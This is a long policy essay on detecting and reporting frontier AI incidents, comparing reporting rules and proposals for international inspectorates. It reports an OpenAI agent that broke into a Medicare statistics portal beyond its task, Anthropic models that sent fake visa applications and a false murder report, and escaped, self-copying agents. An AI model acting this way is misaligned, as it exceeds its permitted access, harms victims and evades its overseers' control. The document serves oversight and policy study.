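Chip counts and power readings can help outsiders detect a large training run, but they provide very little information about what people and agents do with the finished model. Outsiders depend mainly on the companies that run the model for that information. At each step, an agent normally calls a model on a developer's or cloud provider's servers, where the company can log the account, the request and the tools the agent used. A foreign government usually learns about this activity only if the company or a victim reports it.

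### What outsiders can see for themselves

*Signals in the Noise* reports interviews with 14 experts and lists 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. Conversations that users have with AI systems and post online are the easiest to collect. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used them to document hundreds of incidents. Public budgets, purchasing records and code repositories are also easy to search, but the paper rates them as less informative.

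The interviewees had most confidence in monitoring internet traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an escaped agent would probably still need one of them. The study claims that outsiders could do this without special access, but its own table rates the feasibility as only medium. The table rates detecting agents that copy themselves to new machines as low in feasibility for outsiders but high for a regulator with access to company data. That rating is more convincing than the claim about outsiders, because the companies hold most of the records that would reveal such agents.

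When the study appeared in June 2026, nobody had tested these methods on a confirmed loss of control. The agent incidents that companies have disclosed since then would make a good trial. Researchers could check whether any public trace of these incidents existed before the companies or their victims came forward.

### What counts as an incident and who hears about it

Until outsiders have better methods, other governments depend on reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 with 29 standard items, such as the type of harm and the system involved. Under the framework, an event that causes harm is an incident, and one that could plausibly cause harm is a hazard. Companies don't have to use it, but governments could use it to make the reports they collect comparable.

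The European Union, California and New York have binding rules. US federal agencies and the White House have added guidance and demands.

| Scheme | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Do foreign governments see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Actual harm, with hazards recorded separately | Nobody has to report | None | Only if a country shares its reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of the most capable models to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | EU members where appropriate, others only under confidentiality agreements |
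| California | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer | Frontier developers to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No right to see it |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Large developers to a state office | 72 hours | No right to see it |
| US agencies' guidance, October 2026 | Significant actions by an agent that break its operator's controls, and near misses | Companies voluntarily to two federal centres | None for these reports | Only if Washington shares it |
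| White House demand, October 2026 | Any security incident, with no published definition | Companies to the government and those affected | Immediately | Not specified |

EU law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, adds specific deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

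On 16 October 2026 three American federal agencies published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The guidance is useful mainly for its definition of a "control incident". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agent's action must be uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. An agent that breaks into a system on its own initiative has caused a control incident, whereas one that follows instructions a criminal hid in a web page has carried out an ordinary cyberattack. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but the victim suffers the same damage. A country that counts both cases will therefore report more incidents than one that counts only control incidents, even if its AI systems are no more dangerous.

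The White House demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up on 4 October. Six days later it told AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the damage, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force called this a critical national security duty.

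Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted fake visa applications to the State Department and sent a false murder report to the police in Philadelphia. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* accuses the company of hiding the false report for over two months before telling the police. But RMF24 says Anthropic found the incidents in late September, so the company may not have known about the report for much of that time.

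TRT Haber is also premature in presenting the task force's statement as the end of voluntary reporting. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it was unclear how officials would check compliance or punish anyone who ignored the demand. A week later the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its charter proposes studying whether the law should require companies to notify the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has until about 1 February 2027 to make its recommendations.

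### The Medicare breach, day by day

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

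The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from government emails and messages that a minister released in November, which Information Age summarises in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
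| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

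The usual figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) calculates from the dates Albanese gave. That figure seems to use the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The actual interval was just under 83 days.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and did so only when it reviewed earlier agent activity after the Hugging Face incident. It then took about 29 days to tell Australia, and the warning took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. The company said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

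A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the time between discovery and reporting. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the EU code's five-day limit would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before the company's email. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and it is doubtful that the code covered an internal model's breach in Australia that the victim rated "low" in impact. California's rules would probably not have applied, because nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived its own developer. New York's law was not yet in force, and the OECD framework has no deadline.

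The White House demand would have shortened the delay most, by up to 29 days, if it had existed in August and OpenAI had obeyed it. It has no clear legal force, but it calls for companies to cooperate with the affected organisations, whereas the European and Californian duties are mainly to inform a regulator. By 18 September OpenAI had also promised, in a policy of its own, to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. That is a reasonable pace, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

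None of these deadlines would have affected the first 54 days. The federal guidance would be more useful during that period. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance advises companies to define the limits of each agent's task and set traps that reveal when an agent goes beyond them. The nine days inside the Australian government are the easiest to shorten. A network could give every developer one emergency contact in each country, staffed day and night. That contact could immediately alert the national AI institute. In this case, the institute heard about the breach only after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told it.

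### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A late warning would be especially dangerous if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, because Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

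The two governments described the agreement in similar terms, except that the White House said the leaders had chosen to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain.

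In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either government would be able to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. These exchanges would matter more for a shared measurement network than the notification channel, because they could lead to comparable tests. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no mention of them in China's public summary.

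Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an incident might mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche supported a hotline, but warned that the two countries had no shared criteria for using it or for responding.

The third gap is probably the most serious. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an agent broke into the power company by accident. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so Beijing would want evidence it could check, such as the agent's logs or proof that it had been shut down. The channel also depends on good reporting inside each country, because Washington can't tell Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about. If a developer took 54 days to notice a breach, even a perfect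 hotline would not help until then.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI. The commitment could be important, but other countries cannot easily check whether a weapon system waits for a human decision. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent at length but does not mention the incident channel.

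CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but the White House had not published its own account of the meeting by 20 November. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that cooperation could begin with technical information that reveals no secrets, but he considered an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

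### A registry of incidents

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, which they wanted to become public eventually. They also wanted companies to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

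The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may give the EU the powers it needs at home, but it gives governments outside the EU no right to receive reports. An international registry could fill this gap if companies had to report to it, or if national regulators had to pass on the reports they received. The Paris call of November 2026 includes a commitment on early warning, which could support such a registry.

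### Indicators of AI use and AI-led research

An incident registry would be easier to interpret alongside figures on use. Ten incidents in a million hours of agent activity are much less worrying than ten in a thousand hours. Developers could report how many hours their agents worked, how often a person had to approve an action, and how many agents had access to outside networks. These totals would reveal little about individual customers.

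Governments may also want to know how much AI research AI systems are doing themselves. If these systems speed up their own development, capabilities could improve too fast for annual assessments to keep up. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. Language models drafted most of the report's text under human direction and review. The report recommends that frontier companies develop standard ways to track AI-led research, in formats they could later share. It also suggests that governments revisit their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

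The choice of unit could decide whether a company crosses that line. In an invented example, AI systems lead 60 of a company's 100 research tasks. Those 60 would each take a person two hours, while the other 40 would each take 20. The AI-led share is then:

By number of tasks: 60 / 100 = 60%

By working time: (60 × 2) / (60 × 2 + 40 × 20) = 120 / 920 = 13%

A company could publish the first figure to impress investors, or the second if it feared regulation. Institutes would need to agree on the unit and on what it means for an AI system to lead a task. They could then ask several companies to classify the same sample of projects, much as metrologists ask several laboratories to measure the same object.

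Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to share the figures, which could help competitors or attract regulators. They propose voluntary industry-wide commitments, or agreements that governments help to arrange. Otherwise, outsiders would have to guess from indirect signs, which the researchers consider far less reliable.

### Why companies hold reports back

A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them and may appear less safe. In another invented example, company A has 100 incidents, notices 80% of them and reports 90% of those it notices. Company B has 300 incidents, notices 30% and reports half of those:

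A: 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 reports

B: 300 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 45 reports

Company B looks safer even though it had three times as many incidents. The federal guidance recommends that companies test their monitors with simulated attacks and let independent auditors assess how well they detect incidents. If companies also published the share of simulated incidents they caught, readers could correct for poor detection. But readers would still not know how many real incidents a company had noticed and not reported. Audits, whistleblower protection and penalties for concealment are better suited to that problem.

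Clayton, the head of the White House task force, says that companies are responsible when their products hack a website. That is fair to the victims, but a company that expects to pay for every incident it reports has a reason not to look for incidents. Aviation regulators faced the same problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. An AI scheme could similarly reduce fines for prompt reports while leaving victims free to claim compensation. It should not protect companies that act recklessly or conceal what they know.

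A full incident report may describe a company's security systems or a weakness that attackers could still use. Reporting in stages would reduce this risk. The developer could immediately send victims what they need to protect themselves, give regulators more detail within days, and publish a summary once the weakness is fixed. California already exempts its AI incident reports from public records requests and plans to publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027. An international registry could do this too, but a summary that leaves out too much would not help other countries find the same weakness in their own systems.

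Companies also risk breaking competition law if they cooperate too closely. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a narrow legal exemption for safety discussions, and that a lawsuit already accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. The accord that six companies signed in September provides for regular meetings on safety standards, but it is unclear whether that protects them from such lawsuits. They could avoid some of the risk by sending their figures to a government institute that publishes only totals.

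Governments can be secretive too. On 18 September, eight days after OpenAI's email, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask the company not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without "mutual agreement". He had good reason to want repairs finished first, but a registry would need a time limit on such requests. Otherwise, an embarrassed government could delay a warning to others.

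## Proposals for an international institution to monitor frontier AI

An international registry of AI incidents, a register of chips or a shared collection of test results would each need staff, rules and a right to receive reports. No international body has the job of running any of them. In autumn 2026 governments signed two statements that point towards such a body, and researchers had already drafted more detailed plans.

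### What governments have signed

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN on 21 September 2026. Its signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

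The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published that day has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice because its president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Later counts differ because the Call stayed open. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission and noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

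The Call is not binding. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing, although only governments can make testing mandatory. However, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to explore the proposed institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

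Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together for the Paris call, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the earliest list, with six states. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also listed nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

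The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers agreed to disclose what their models can do and to build in ways of shutting them down, even during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "as appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and both sides saw value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing warnings quickly. The declaration recognises that NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, can help make test results comparable, but gives it no money or new powers.

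The declaration is weaker than the Call on a new institution, recognising only the value of exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names verification among the areas where participants wanted quick results, but the Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, omits the word. No version explains how verification would work.

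On these lists, 24 countries had signed at least one of the two statements, and five had signed both. All ten members of NAAIMES except South Korea and the United States were represented.

### Britain's plan, Washington and Beijing

The UK will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). By the end of November the plan had been named the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

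Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports. The precedent is stronger than it may sound because the G20 also created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, which checks whether its members have carried out agreed reforms even though it has no treaty behind it.

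Britain presents itself as an "honest broker" with close ties to Washington and decent relations with China and India. British officials have told AI companies that they expect full visibility of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. The report appeared in the same week that the White House reportedly asked two companies to keep new models from British testers. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has called for more international cooperation on testing, which gives Burnham some support at home (Smout and Piper, *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*).

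The timetable may be the plan's weakest point. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a "coalition of the willing" that has very little time to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the talks stall, Britain could be left without either the agreement or the law.

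The United States has preferred groups that it leads. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India, the UK and the United Arab Emirates, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The signatories will set up working groups on supply chains, security and the adoption of AI, but the agreement does not provide for any measurement. China is not a member, and the United States deals with it separately through the planned incident channel and talks on AI safety.

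China's position is less clear. In February 2025, it and 60 other countries signed a broader AI declaration at a summit in Paris, but the United States and the UK refused to sign (Aktuálně.cz, *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*). That July, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. China therefore does not oppose international AI bodies in general, but it was on neither list in autumn 2026, when the UK signed the Paris text and the subject had narrowed to the control of frontier models.

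### An inspectorate modelled on arms control

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They introduce the comparison with the example of thirty American inspectors who lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The comparison is a blog post from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, so its statistics are preliminary.

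In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the states inspecting each other, and 4.9% used inspectors from an international organisation. In treaties with more members, 47.4% used inspectors from an international organisation. If the comparison covers all 99 mechanisms, the percentages for international inspectors fit 3 out of 61 in two-party treaties and 18 out of 38 in larger ones.

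The arithmetic of mutual inspection helps to explain the pattern. If n states all inspect one another, there are n(n − 1) inspection relationships:

2 states: 2 × 1 = 2

20 states: 20 × 19 = 380

A central inspectorate needs only 20 agreements for 20 states, and its findings are harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation against another. But by the same count, 20 of the 38 mechanisms in larger treaties had no such inspectors, and the figures do not show which kind worked better.

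Organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new body with three layers. A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and would visit others when a state asked or the data looked unusual. An unusual computing pattern would trigger an inspection automatically, without a state having to make an accusation.

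The new body would emphasize constant remote measurement, as the CTBTO does, but it would be modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has experience working with industry. The OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. The three researchers leave aside whether the United States and China would accept such a treaty.

### An agency that grows out of the AI institutes

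Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from institutions that already exist. He wants the AI institutes to develop into an International AI Agency in five phases:

1. The institutes test a new generation of models.
2. Their network sets up ways to share data and do joint research.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards.
4. The institutes compare what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, and try out remote monitoring of chips.
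5. Auditors visit the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

Like the IAEA, the agency would both monitor safety and help members benefit from AI, for example through training and access to computing. These benefits would give countries without an AI industry a reason to join. Belfield also wants a permanent secretariat for the summits, because each host government otherwise starts again with its own staff.

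A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give members a stronger incentive by allowing only countries that met the agency's standards to import large quantities of the most advanced chips. This threat works because chips become outdated within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that excluded countries would find it unfair.

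The first phase of this plan has largely happened, mainly through British and American testing, but the second has stalled. NAAIMES still has no system for sharing results from unreleased models, and the American centre no longer publishes its own. Belfield assumed the United States would want its allies to see the evidence, and he expected results to go at least to partner governments and probably to the public.

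He does not expect quick progress on inspections either. The IAEA did not settle on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, by his count thirteen years after its founding.

### A coalition that limits training

The most demanding design comes from MIRI, a non-profit that wants AI development halted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes a full treaty text. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building an AI system capable of destroying humanity until researchers know how to make one safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

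The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which American developers once had to report a run. Well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would show its code and training data to a technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

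Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at full speed. If a hidden cluster of this size used 40% of its capacity, it would need:

10²² / (6.3 × 10¹⁵) = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ / (6.3 × 10¹⁵) = 160 million seconds, or about 5 years

Someone cheating on a small scale could therefore break the permission rule within weeks, but would need years to complete a training run of the banned size. Better algorithms would let them reach the same capability sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and the five-year run would then take less than ten weeks. The draft therefore also prohibits research into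 more efficient training. Inspectors would enforce this prohibition partly by interviewing researchers and keeping track of where they work.

Few governments would accept that today. Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will does not exist, and that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI and risk exposing secrets. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. For now, the draft is most useful as a detailed account of what verifying a halt would require, even for readers who don't want one.

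### How the designs differ

| | Treaty organisation (Uppsala) | Agency built on AI institutes | US–Chinese coalition (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Many states | Probably US allies, without China | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible |
| Legal form | A treaty and a new organisation | Informal cooperation that grows into an agency, plus a chip agreement | A treaty with binding limits on training |
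| What it collects | Grid, chip export and cloud data, voluntary readings | Test results and company documents, later chip readings | Chip locations, plans for training runs, code and training data |
| Who sees the data | Members, details open | Partner institutes first | The United States and China see everything |
| Staff | Professional inspectors | The institutes' own staff, later auditors | A technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors |
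| Strongest power | Automatic inspections | Withholding advanced chips | Stopping a training run |
| First step | Not specified | Joint evaluations | Transparency and confidence-building |

The designs differ most on who can order an inspection. Under MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site) needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council. That council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection in its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

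The automatic trigger in the Uppsala proposal is meant to solve this problem. As its three authors point out, states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. A computer has no such fear, but it does make mistakes. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, the network tests the readings from each one weekly, and 1% of the tests give a false alarm:

100 × 52 × 0.01 = 52 false alarms a year

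MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If every alarm led to an inspection, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.4% to stay within that limit, even if nobody cheated. The best experiments on recognising training from chip readings have not yet achieved a rate that low. An alarm could instead lead to a request for an explanation, with an inspection only if the answer was unconvincing, but someone would have to judge the answer.

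Both designs would protect states' own methods of watching each other. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that forbid states to interfere with another's satellites and similar instruments come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. MIRI's draft extends both rules to every member, which would be new for a treaty of this size. This would add little burden for members, because the satellites are already in orbit.

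### A small club or a wide membership

The main advantage of a club is that it can share secrets. Take an invented case in which each member has a 2% chance of leaking a given piece of information, independently of the others:

3 members: 1 − 0.98³ = 6%

10 members: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

190 members: 1 − 0.98¹⁹⁰ = 98%

Real governments do not leak independently or equally often, but a company deciding whether to hand over results from an unreleased model will make a similar calculation. A club of allies can also start sooner because it already has security rules and secure channels. Belfield gives three reasons why China would probably stay out: general hostility, its objections to American chip controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. He adds that democratic states should not hold themselves back with safeguards that others ignore.

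The case for including China is that a club without it could not monitor the AI development its members worry about most. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped frontier AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and no others did, they estimated that another country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. American threats to withhold chips are also less persuasive to China because it already makes its own. Belfield accepts that a forum with all the main developers could reduce their temptation to undercut one another on safety.

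Countries without AI companies can argue instead that an escaped agent can break into a computer anywhere, as happened in Australia, and that the victim needs a warning regardless of its country's alliances. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for signing the Call, saying that the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). In return, these countries can host auditors, test models in their own languages and report incidents that the developer has missed.

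Even an organisation with many members would have gaps. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty that China leads. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a possible model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

Which countries are included can depend on the kind of data. Every country should be able to receive incident warnings and agreed testing methods, since withholding them protects very little. Results from unreleased models will probably stay with a few trusted governments, at least until the network has shown that it can keep them confidential. An agreement to limit training would have to include China to verify what Chinese developers do. Belfield describes how the early AI summits already had one track with China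 and a smaller one for American allies.

In a two-level network, though, outer members would have to trust conclusions they could not check. MIRI's council could invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but only when both the United States and China agreed. A fairer rule might give outer members a few rotating seats and the right to see how the inner group reached its conclusions.

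### Objections to inspecting AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise three objections to their own comparison. The first is dual use. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it knows that something is wrong, whereas a cluster of AI chips may be running a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some arms control inspections never required.

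MIRI's draft avoids having to judge what a model is for by counting operations, which an inspector can check. This inevitably catches harmless projects, so the draft lets the technical body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medicine and safety tests. Belfield argues for compute thresholds because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. He admits that his plans would be much less attractive if powerful models stopped needing so much computation.

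An international institution would also have difficulty matching industry pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn USD 80,000 to 130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn USD 500,000 to 3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service, which forces experienced people to leave.

An inspectorate would need frontier engineers for only some of its tasks. People from other professions can read satellite images, check meters and compare customs records. Hiring 50 top specialists at USD 500,000 each would cost USD 25 million a year, about 18% of the CTBTO's 2025 budget, so money alone is not the obstacle. However, members may be reluctant to pay an inspector several times what they pay their own officials. National institutes could lend staff instead, though a borrowed expert who hopes to return to industry has a conflict of interest.

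The third objection concerns speed. The inspection rules for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work, but AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. If every member had to ratify each revision, a treaty would always be out of date.

MIRI's draft deals with this by letting the head of the technical body change a compute threshold immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This is fast enough, but it gives one official power over an industry worth trillions of dollars, and because the United States and China can each veto approval, a change that either opposes would last only 30 days. A more modest version would let experts update testing methods and reporting formats without a vote, and leave limits on companies to governments.

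Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear inspections because software has no physical form. Belfield replies that training is physical even if the finished model is not. This is a good answer for the largest training runs, but not for small or scattered ones.

### Why scientific panels are not monitoring networks

Two international efforts already assess the risks of frontier AI. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the first AI summit. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on loss of control, on 21 September 2026. UN Secretary-General Guterres presents the panel as a source of evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

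Their experts review evidence that others have produced. They do not test every new model or meter data centres, and they have no right to receive incident reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a similar role. It draws overall conclusions from thousands of studies, while weather services and research institutes take the measurements.

Australia announced the Medicare breach on 24 September, three days after the UN panel's brief appeared, although the agent had broken in three months earlier. The panel's members could not have considered the case unless someone had told them privately. Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier companies and AI institutes to engage with the panel, which might bring it such information sooner, but the companies would still choose what to disclose.

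The Call for Control proposes an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. A panel would also be too slow for this job, because somebody has to test the model soon enough for the meeting to be useful. The panel could instead help decide which measurements are worth collecting and whether the thresholds make sense. It would be a better judge of a network's results if it had not produced them itself.

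## What made measurement networks last or fail

The networks for weather, nuclear tests, influenza and metrology all still operate, so they alone can't show why such networks fail. The Treaty on Open Skies, which let states photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft, is a useful addition because it worked for almost two decades and then lost its two most important members. The table compares these five cases with NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes.

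| | Weather | Nuclear tests | Influenza | Metrology | Open Skies | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members measure | Atmosphere and oceans | Waves and radioactivity from explosions | Viruses from patients | Physical quantities | Military sites and movements, from the air | Abilities and safeguards of AI models |
| Who holds the instruments | National weather services | Host countries, under CTBTO standards | National laboratories | National institutes | States, using jointly certified cameras | Institutes run the tests, but companies own most of the models |
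| What a member gets back | Everyone's observations and global forecasts | All raw data and bulletins | Advice on vaccine strains, reagents, promised vaccine doses | Recognition of its certificates abroad | Copies of any member's images | Testing methods and joint findings |
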